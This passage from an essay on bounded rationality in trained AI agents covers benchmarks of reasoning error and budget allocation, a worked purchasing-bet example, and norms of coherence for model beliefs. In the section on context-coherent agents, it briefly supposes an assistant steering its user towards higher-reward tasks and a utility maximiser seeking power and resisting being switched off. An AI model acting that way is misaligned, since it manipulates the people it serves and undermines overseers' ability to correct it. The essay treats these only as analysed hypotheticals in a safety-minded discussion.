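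Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs each. Random error made up the largest share of total error on the questions where models reasoned longest. Since hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs above and below the median length on each question. Random error made up a much larger share of total error in the longer runs, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

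The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, random errors made up a smaller share of all errors in the larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Some of that rise may be a side effect of improvement, because a model that sometimes answers a question correctly is doing better than one that always fails it.

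The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known right answer, where they think the training objective was sound. They acknowledge that consistent errors could account for most mistakes if training rewards the wrong thing.

By the ideal standard, random error always counts against an agent unless its options are equally good. It need not count against a bounded agent. The bounded agent that Ortega and colleagues describe sometimes picks the worse option because deliberation uses limited resources. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32. Averaging 32 answers takes 32 times as much computation as producing one, which may be worthwhile for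 a medical question but not for a quiz.

### Changing strategy as problems grow

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for signs that models adjust their reasoning to the task. The test problems resemble a panel of switches, two of which control a lamp by some logical rule. The model has to identify those two switches from a record of trials. It can check each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit.

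With three switches there are only 3 pairs to check, but with sixteen there are 120. The researchers gave 3,000 such problems to four models: DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next. As the number of switches grew, the models shifted from checking pairs to elimination. They shifted less, or hardly at all, when the lamp lit up if exactly one of the two switches was on. Elimination can be less effective under that rule. If eight of sixteen switches are on and the lamp is lit, it leaves 64 possible pairs, compared with 28 under a rule that requires both switches to be on.

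Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality, the best use of limited computation, emerges even though nobody rewarded the models for saving effort. The results show that models adapt to the task, but the conclusion goes further. The task set no limit on reasoning and no penalty for it, so the researchers inferred from the models' behaviour that elimination sometimes took too much computation to be worthwhile. As with resource-rational explanations of human behaviour, this kind of inference can make almost any choice look optimal. The best statistical model of the switch, based on the number of pairs and trials, also explained little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

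Models may also spend too much effort on easy tasks. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that spent several minutes re-reading a website's files to replace one icon. They propose that an agent should estimate how much of a project a task involves, do the minimum, and look further only if a check fails. Their main result, from a simulator with no language model, is that this policy reduced costs by 85% compared with reading everything first. The saving was only 16% compared with a policy that already adapted how much it read.

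GPT-4o was the only language model tested, on five edits to a real software library, with three runs for each edit and policy. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files on average. With the estimate-first instructions, it used 18% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than with the read-everything instructions, and 4% fewer than with ordinary ones. The instructions made little difference on the simplest edits. GPT-4o therefore wasted some effort when told to be thorough, but much less than the simulation assumed.

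### Six problems on one budget

A fixed budget and a clear goal make it easier to judge whether a model uses limited computation well. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest contains three easy problems, two medium and one hard. The model was instructed to get as many correct answers as possible within one budget for all six problems.

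Without tools, the budget limited the tokens a model could write. With tools, it limited actions such as running a program, but written reasoning and saving an answer did not count towards it. The researchers first measured each model's use without a limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount. The same percentage could give very different budgets. For mathematics without tools, the 20% budget was 19,161 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 229 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran with extended reasoning switched off.

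To find out what each model could have achieved, they ran it on every problem alone at five budget levels, five times per level. A program then tried all 46,656 ways of assigning the six problems one of these levels or nothing, and kept the affordable one with the highest expected number of correct answers. The gap ratio compares this hindsight score with what the model achieved in the contest:

gap ratio = (hindsight score − contest score) / hindsight score

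DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 2.34 correct answers in mathematics without tools on the 20% budget, and its hindsight score was 3.94. The gap ratio is therefore (3.94 − 2.34) / 3.94, or about 41%.

The main results cover 72 combinations of six models, three subjects, two budgets, and contests with or without tools. The hindsight score was higher in 71 of them and tied in the other, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools and a budget of one action. The largest gap ratio was 82%, for GPT-5.5 in abstract reasoning without tools, but the model had just 36 tokens for all six problems in that case.

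### Hindsight and attainable policies

A model in the contest could not follow the hindsight allocation, because that allocation relies on 150 earlier runs on the same six problems. Suppose a model can work on only one of two problems, and it can solve one but not the other, with no way to tell which. Any policy then solves half a problem on average, while the hindsight score is 1, so the gap ratio is 50% even for a model that does as well as possible. Like the ideal agent at the safe, which knows the code, the hindsight program has information the model lacks. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model could have done better.

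Choosing the best results after the fact also tends to inflate the hindsight score. If a model solved a problem half the time at every budget level, the best of its five observed success rates would average about 75%. The published scores also don't quite match the described method. The smallest share is 5% of a model's unlimited use, so a 20% budget should cover at most four problems, but three of the hindsight scores without tools are above four, and the highest is 4.30.

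Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget. On the 80% budget without tools, the equal split did better for three of the six models according to their summary, and for four according to their detailed results. This comparison also relies on hindsight, even though any model could divide its budget equally, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 earlier runs solved it within a sixth of the budget. If each run had a 10% chance of doing so, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time.

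Other findings don't depend on hindsight. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, on both budgets, although the problems came in random order. On the 20% budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the tokens, compared with an even share of 17%. Working in order is reasonable for a model that can't judge difficulty in advance, but using half the budget on whichever problem comes first is hard to defend. Seeing six problems at once was not the main difficulty, since accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average when the researchers showed two of the models all six but asked them to solve only one.

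The most useful evidence comes from rules that a model can follow during the contest. Wang and colleagues tested two such rules on three models, with tools and the 20% budget. Under the coverage rule, a model could not take a second action that used the budget on any problem until it had taken one on every problem. The second rule kept this restriction and also allowed only one further check on an answer that hadn't changed. Software enforced both rules without using any information about the correct answers.

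| Model and subject | Actions allowed | No rule | Coverage rule | Coverage and checking limit | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
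| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3, programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

Coverage with the checking limit beat the model's own allocation in six of the nine rows, so the result doesn't depend on picking the better rule afterwards. In the other three rows, both rules did worse than no rule.

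Both rules helped all three models in programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since compiling and testing a program shows whether more work on it is likely to help. The size of the budgets may also matter. Seven or eight actions are enough to try all six problems, but with two or three, the coverage rule can do little except stop a model from using them all on the same problem. All three models therefore did worse in programming than they would have under a policy available at the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have solved 1.5 more problems per contest by trying each one before returning to any.

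## Whom do norms for a trained agent bind, and what is it able to do?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved more programming problems when software made it try every problem before returning to any. This does not show that the model should have worked that way without the software. Training produced the way it divides a budget, and the model may have had no means of changing that habit halfway through a contest. The fault, if there is one, could also lie with the developers who trained the model, or with whoever set it to work without such a rule.

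A trained model's abilities also depend heavily on its setting. The same model can fail at a task when it has to answer immediately and succeed when it can write out its working or use a calculator, so "ought implies can" may excuse it in one setting but not in another.

### One bet under four conditions

Suppose a firm uses a language model to decide on small purchases. A supplier offers the model a €50 ticket that pays €100 if all twenty parts of a machine last the year. Each part has a 95% chance of lasting, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all twenty last is 0.95^20, or about 35.8%, so buying the ticket loses €14.15 on average. When the model has to answer immediately, it estimates the chance at 80% and buys the ticket.

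A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through its network. If the firm allows only one token, "buy" or "decline", the model must decide in one pass. It can decline in Schwarz's sense, because it would have declined if it had believed the right figure. But it can't work out the figure in one pass, so nobody can require it to decline on the ground that the ticket is worth only €35.85.

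The agent at the safe couldn't work out the code either, but it knew it didn't know the code, and that was reason enough to walk away. The purchasing model may have no such warning. If something in its processing reliably marks the questions it tends to get wrong, it could decline for that reason, and one could criticise it for buying; otherwise it could decline only by luck.

A trained model can pass Schwarz's test even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) are fixed. One might object that the model can never do anything except what it does, because its weights determine how it responds. But if physics determines what human brains do, the same argument would also excuse every human choice.

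A model can do more if it can write before it answers. Squaring 0.95 four times gives 0.9025, 0.8145, 0.6634 and 0.4401, and the last figure is the chance that sixteen parts survive. Multiplying that by 0.8145, the chance that the other four survive, gives 0.358. A model that can do these five multiplications reliably is able to find the answer.

Whether the agent *starts* working out the sums also depends on its training, so it matters when it would. If it usually works them out before spending money but didn't this time, it resembles someone who could have checked their answer to the bat-and-ball problem and didn't. If it only does so when a user asks, the ability depends on the user, and much of the responsibility for the lost money is the user's.

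Tools extend the model's abilities further. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes a bare language model, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards, from an agent, which puts such a model in a continuing loop with goals, memory and tools. On this definition the bare model isn't an agent, so someone who says that the purchasing agent should have used its calculator is talking about the whole system. With memory, the agent could also save a note after a bad purchase to calculate before buying anything that depends on several conditions, and it would do better next month with the same weights.

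A calculator can correct an agent's arithmetic, but not a mistaken assumption that the parts fail independently. If the twenty parts share a power supply, they may tend to fail together, and the chance that all of them last could be as high as 95%. An agent that still multiplied the twenty separate probabilities would underestimate that chance and turn down a good ticket.

Foster also separates what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. The purchasing agent might be able to paste the firm's figures into a website that would do the sum. If the firm has forbidden this, the agent has an excuse for not doing it, but the excuse has nothing to do with computing power.

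After retraining on many such questions, the model might answer "36%" in a single pass, but that doesn't show that it could have done so before. It can't retrain itself between the offer and the reply, and it usually has no influence over whether anyone else retrains it. A person who is bad at arithmetic could have taken a course, so one can at least criticise their earlier self, as Hedden allowed in the case of Professor Procrastinate, but the model never had that opportunity. Its developers can give it the ability by retraining it, so any requirement to do so falls on them.

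### Agents, developers and examiners

Someone who says the model "should" have put the chance at 35.8% may mean only that 80% is wrong. This judgement is like an exam mark, and it is the same under all four conditions because the right answer doesn't depend on what the model can compute. A firm choosing between two models needs such marks and need not care why one model scores lower. Requirements, however, do depend on ability, and they can fall on the agent, its developers, or the firm that decides which tools to give it.

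Russell and Subramanian defended a standard for programs partly by arguing that "it is over programs that designers have control". That was true of their mail sorter, whose designer could put its reading procedures in any order. The developers of a language model control only the process that produces the program, and the same process can produce noticeably different models from different random starting points.

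A standard for developers therefore has to apply to the training process. Suppose that one process yields a model worth 90 four times in five and a model worth 10 otherwise, while another always yields a model worth 78. Each training run costs 4. Developers who release whatever they get should choose the second process, which is worth 74 on average after training costs, compared with 70 for the first. But if they can test models at negligible cost and retrain until they get a good one, the first process takes 1.25 runs on average, so it costs 5 and leaves 85. A standard can require these developers to test their models, as long as the tests can tell the two kinds apart, but it cannot require them to produce the good model on the first run.

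Developers also write some of an agent's software line by line. Foster points out that checking every course of action an open-ended agent might generate may be intractable, and recommends enforcing the most important limits in a small, trusted program outside the model. The firm could use such a program to block any purchase above €20 that depends on several conditions unless it comes with a calculation. Russell and Subramanian's remark still holds for this part of the agent.

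### Which models have beliefs that ought to cohere?

Norms of coherence apply to a model only if it has beliefs of the kind that ought to cohere. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational agents, which fall short of norms that apply to them, from arational things such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply. They argue that language models can belong to either group, depending on their training.

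Their argument relies on what beliefs are for. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one isn't. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states function to help predict text. Even if some of these states represent the world, a false one that improves the predictions isn't defective, so it isn't a belief. Demanding consistency from such a model would also be odd, because the text it has to model is full of contradictions.

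Further training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new function, which may make them beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that training on text selected for its truth, or connecting a model to the world through a camera, could do the same. Once a model's states aim at truth, contradictory beliefs can't all meet that aim, and the argument that coherent credences are more accurate applies to models as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true, and leave open exactly what a connection to the truth requires.

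To apply probability theory, one also needs to know how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues propose putting the question "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, and then to all the ways of saying no. The model's credence in p is

cr(p) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose someone asks the purchasing model whether all twenty parts will last, and it gives 48% probability to replies that mean yes, 12% to replies that mean no and 40% to evasions. Excluding evasions, its credence that all the parts will last is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. If the same method gives a credence of 0.5 that at least one part will fail, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.3 rather than 1.

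Hofweber and colleagues note that the method would fail for a model that can lie. It can also go wrong with an honest model, because the formula can measure how consistently the model answers rather than how strongly it believes. Someone who is 80% sure of rain will usually say yes every time, not four times in five. Similarly, a model that had correctly calculated a 35.8% chance might almost always answer "no", and the formula would then give it a credence near 0.

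Another difficulty is that Hofweber and colleagues argue from the function of an internal state, not from what the model can do. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is defective, but it hasn't broken any obligation. Beliefs may differ from thermometer readings in a way that makes coherence a requirement, but having a function isn't enough to show this. The argument gives a good reason to rate models lower for incoherence. To require coherence, one would also have to show that the model could have found and removed the inconsistency.

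The question of whom a norm binds matters most when beliefs change. Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for revising beliefs in response to evidence don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. When developers edit a model to correct a false belief, they change it from outside rather than giving it reasons to change its view. They add that the resulting beliefs ought to be coherent, however they came about. But suppose an edit makes the model believe that one part of a machine has failed, without changing its belief that all twenty parts are working. The editors could have checked for the conflict, while the model may have had no occasion to notice it, so the editors should be criticised for it, not the model.

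Even evidence of incoherence is hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to aim at the truth or may be accurately reproducing contradictory training text. In related work, the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose inconsistency they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how inconsistent the text was, and the researchers take this as largely supporting the idea that rational norms affect models. But a model that merely fitted its data would show the same pattern. It would be better evidence if truthfulness training made a model more coherent than the text it had learned from.

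### Errors that are reasonable for the resources

If coherence norms do apply to the purchasing model, its answer of 80% may still come from a sensible shortcut. The chance that four parts all last is 81%, so a habit of answering somewhat below 95% works well for a handful of parts and badly for twenty. In a 2023 discussion of apparent cognitive biases in language models, Thorstad was cautiously optimistic about how common real biases are, but he accepted that some exist and that people should work to reduce them.

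Deciding whether the 80% is such a bias requires knowing how many parts the model's questions usually have and whether a single pass could have produced anything better.

Foster proposes that engineers make similar allowances when they judge software. Engineers normally call a program correct if its output meets a specification, and treat the resources it used as a separate matter. Foster suggests that an agent's correctness may have to depend on the information, time and resources it had when it decided, so an agent could behave correctly and still fail at its task.

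One measure that Foster discusses is regret:

regret = V\* − V^π

Here V^π is the value the agent's policy achieves, and V\* is the value the best policy would achieve with full information. For the ticket, full information means knowing in advance whether the parts will last. Someone who knew this would buy only in the 35.8% of cases where the ticket pays, and would make €17.92 on average. An agent that declines makes nothing, so its regret is €17.92, even though declining was the best choice on the evidence. An agent that buys has a regret of about €32. Better arithmetic could have prevented only the difference of €14.15.

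Foster also mentions satisficing criteria, which set a level of performance that is good enough given the agent's resources. These fit better with "ought implies can". They would also take account of how an agent handles its own limits, since Foster counts deciding how much to compute, or when to call in a human supervisor, as part of an agent's task. A model that can't do the necessary calculation may still be able to pass the decision to someone who can.

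But if a standard adjusts to the agent's resources, the firm can meet it by taking resources away. It could withhold the calculator and call the agent correct because it decides reasonably for an agent without one. We should therefore make allowances for the agent only if we also ask whether the firm should have supplied the calculator. Here it should have, because a calculator costs far less than the firm loses on a few tickets.

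### Agents that are coherent only within a context

Besides reducing a model's incoherence, developers can ask how much coherence to aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no general requirement to maximise expected utility, citing Camara's theorems and Thornley's reply to the money-pump arguments. If they are right, developers are free to build agents that don't maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour systems that behave like tools, with definite preferences about how to do a task but none about which task they do.

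Developers have reason not to train an assistant to be a fully coherent maximiser. People often have no settled preference between, say, two careers, and such an assistant might steer them towards one anyway. For many kinds of goals, a maximiser would also have reason to gain power and resist being switched off.

Rewarding an agent differently in each context doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reward for reaching a state depends on the context, such as the user's current instruction. An agent that cares about the sum of these rewards over time also cares about which contexts it is in. For example, suppose an assistant gets 10 points an hour for checking sums and 4 for preparing tax returns. It would get 80 points for an eight-hour day of sums but only 32 for a day of tax returns, so it has an incentive to talk its user into giving it sums.

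Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solve this by making different schedules of contexts incomparable. If the schedule is sums in the morning and tax returns in the afternoon, the agent ranks all the ways that day could go, and prefers accurate tax returns to careless ones. But it has a preferential gap between that day and a day spent entirely on sums, like the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, so the extra points no longer give it a reason to influence the user's instructions.

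A preferential gap removes an agent's incentive to steer its user but doesn't forbid steering. An agent with no preference between two schedules could still push its user towards one out of habit, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that it would have no reliable tendency to do so. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale, and that fully coherent agents might also be safe, for example if those agents stay uncertain about what they should maximise. Their proposal is a norm for developers, who can reward behaviour consistent with such gaps but can't write them directly into a trained model.

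### Pressure towards coherence

Even if developers produced such an agent, it might not stay that way. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers such as Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have traditionally expected advanced AI systems to act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument is that incoherent preferences waste resources, so a capable system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove them, and competition would favour systems that waste less.

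A system that could rewrite itself would in effect be its own developer. Because it could retrain itself, some of the requirements that now apply to developers could apply to the system as well.

But the argument only predicts how agents will turn out, and doesn't show that they *ought* to be coherent. The pressure it describes applies only when an inconsistency loses the agent more than fixing it would. Camara's results suggest that some inconsistencies would remain, since a tractable method that breaks the axioms can outperform every tractable method that obeys them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite economic research on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility.

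Tests of existing models are compatible with some pressure of this kind. Larger models choose more consistently between pairs of outcomes, but models still give inconsistent answers when researchers ask them for prices. Even partial pressure would concern a developer who wants gaps between contexts, because further training for performance might close them. The developer would have to test for them again after each round of training.

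Knowing that an agent is coherent would also tell us little about what it will do, because even doing nothing maximises some utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend predicting an AI system's behaviour by looking at how its developers train it, which systems succeed in competition, and which computations are feasible.

### What ideal agents reveal about trained ones

Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a general mathematical theory of agency, disagree about how much one can learn from ideal agents. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum, but no biologist can calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of its traits. If intelligence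 is like fitness, the idea of a perfectly rational agent may be no more useful than that of a perfectly fit animal. The wiki page also reports disagreement about what exactly is in dispute.

Some researchers replied that the comparison with fitness supports their work, because the theory of evolution transformed biology without an exact formula for fitness. One counterargument was that engineers can build many layers of technology on a theory only if its predictions are very precise, and that people might learn little about real AI systems from a rough theory of rationality. Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticised.

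Yudkowsky has defended what he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before considering the limits of real computers. He argues that someone who can't do even that is confused about the problem itself. Chess partly supports his view. The minimax method defines a good move, and chess programs have used shortened versions of it, but the method doesn't specify which shortcuts will work.

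In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair wrote that it was hard to think of experiments relevant to this kind of work. Powerful agents didn't exist yet, and he thought researchers needed a better understanding of what they already knew, much as people developed the theory of computation largely without experiments. A commenter objected that humans and present AI models are both available for testing, and asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that covers neither to apply to the first powerful AI systems. Another commenter answered that Turing machines and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity came from thinking, not from experiments. The first commenter replied that scientists had then tested such theories thoroughly against observations.

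Altair's point about powerful agents is weaker now that systems like those Foster describes pursue goals with tools over hours or days. The two sides also want different things from a theory, one to mark an agent's answers and the other to predict its behaviour. Marking answers against an ideal theory requires no experiments. Probability theory alone is enough to show that 80% is the wrong chance for twenty parts, and to calculate how much the agent would lose on a €50 ticket by making that mistake. But the firm can't predict from it whether its agent will use the calculator when a supplier offers a ticket on thirty parts. To find that out, the firm would have to offer the agent some tickets and see what it does.
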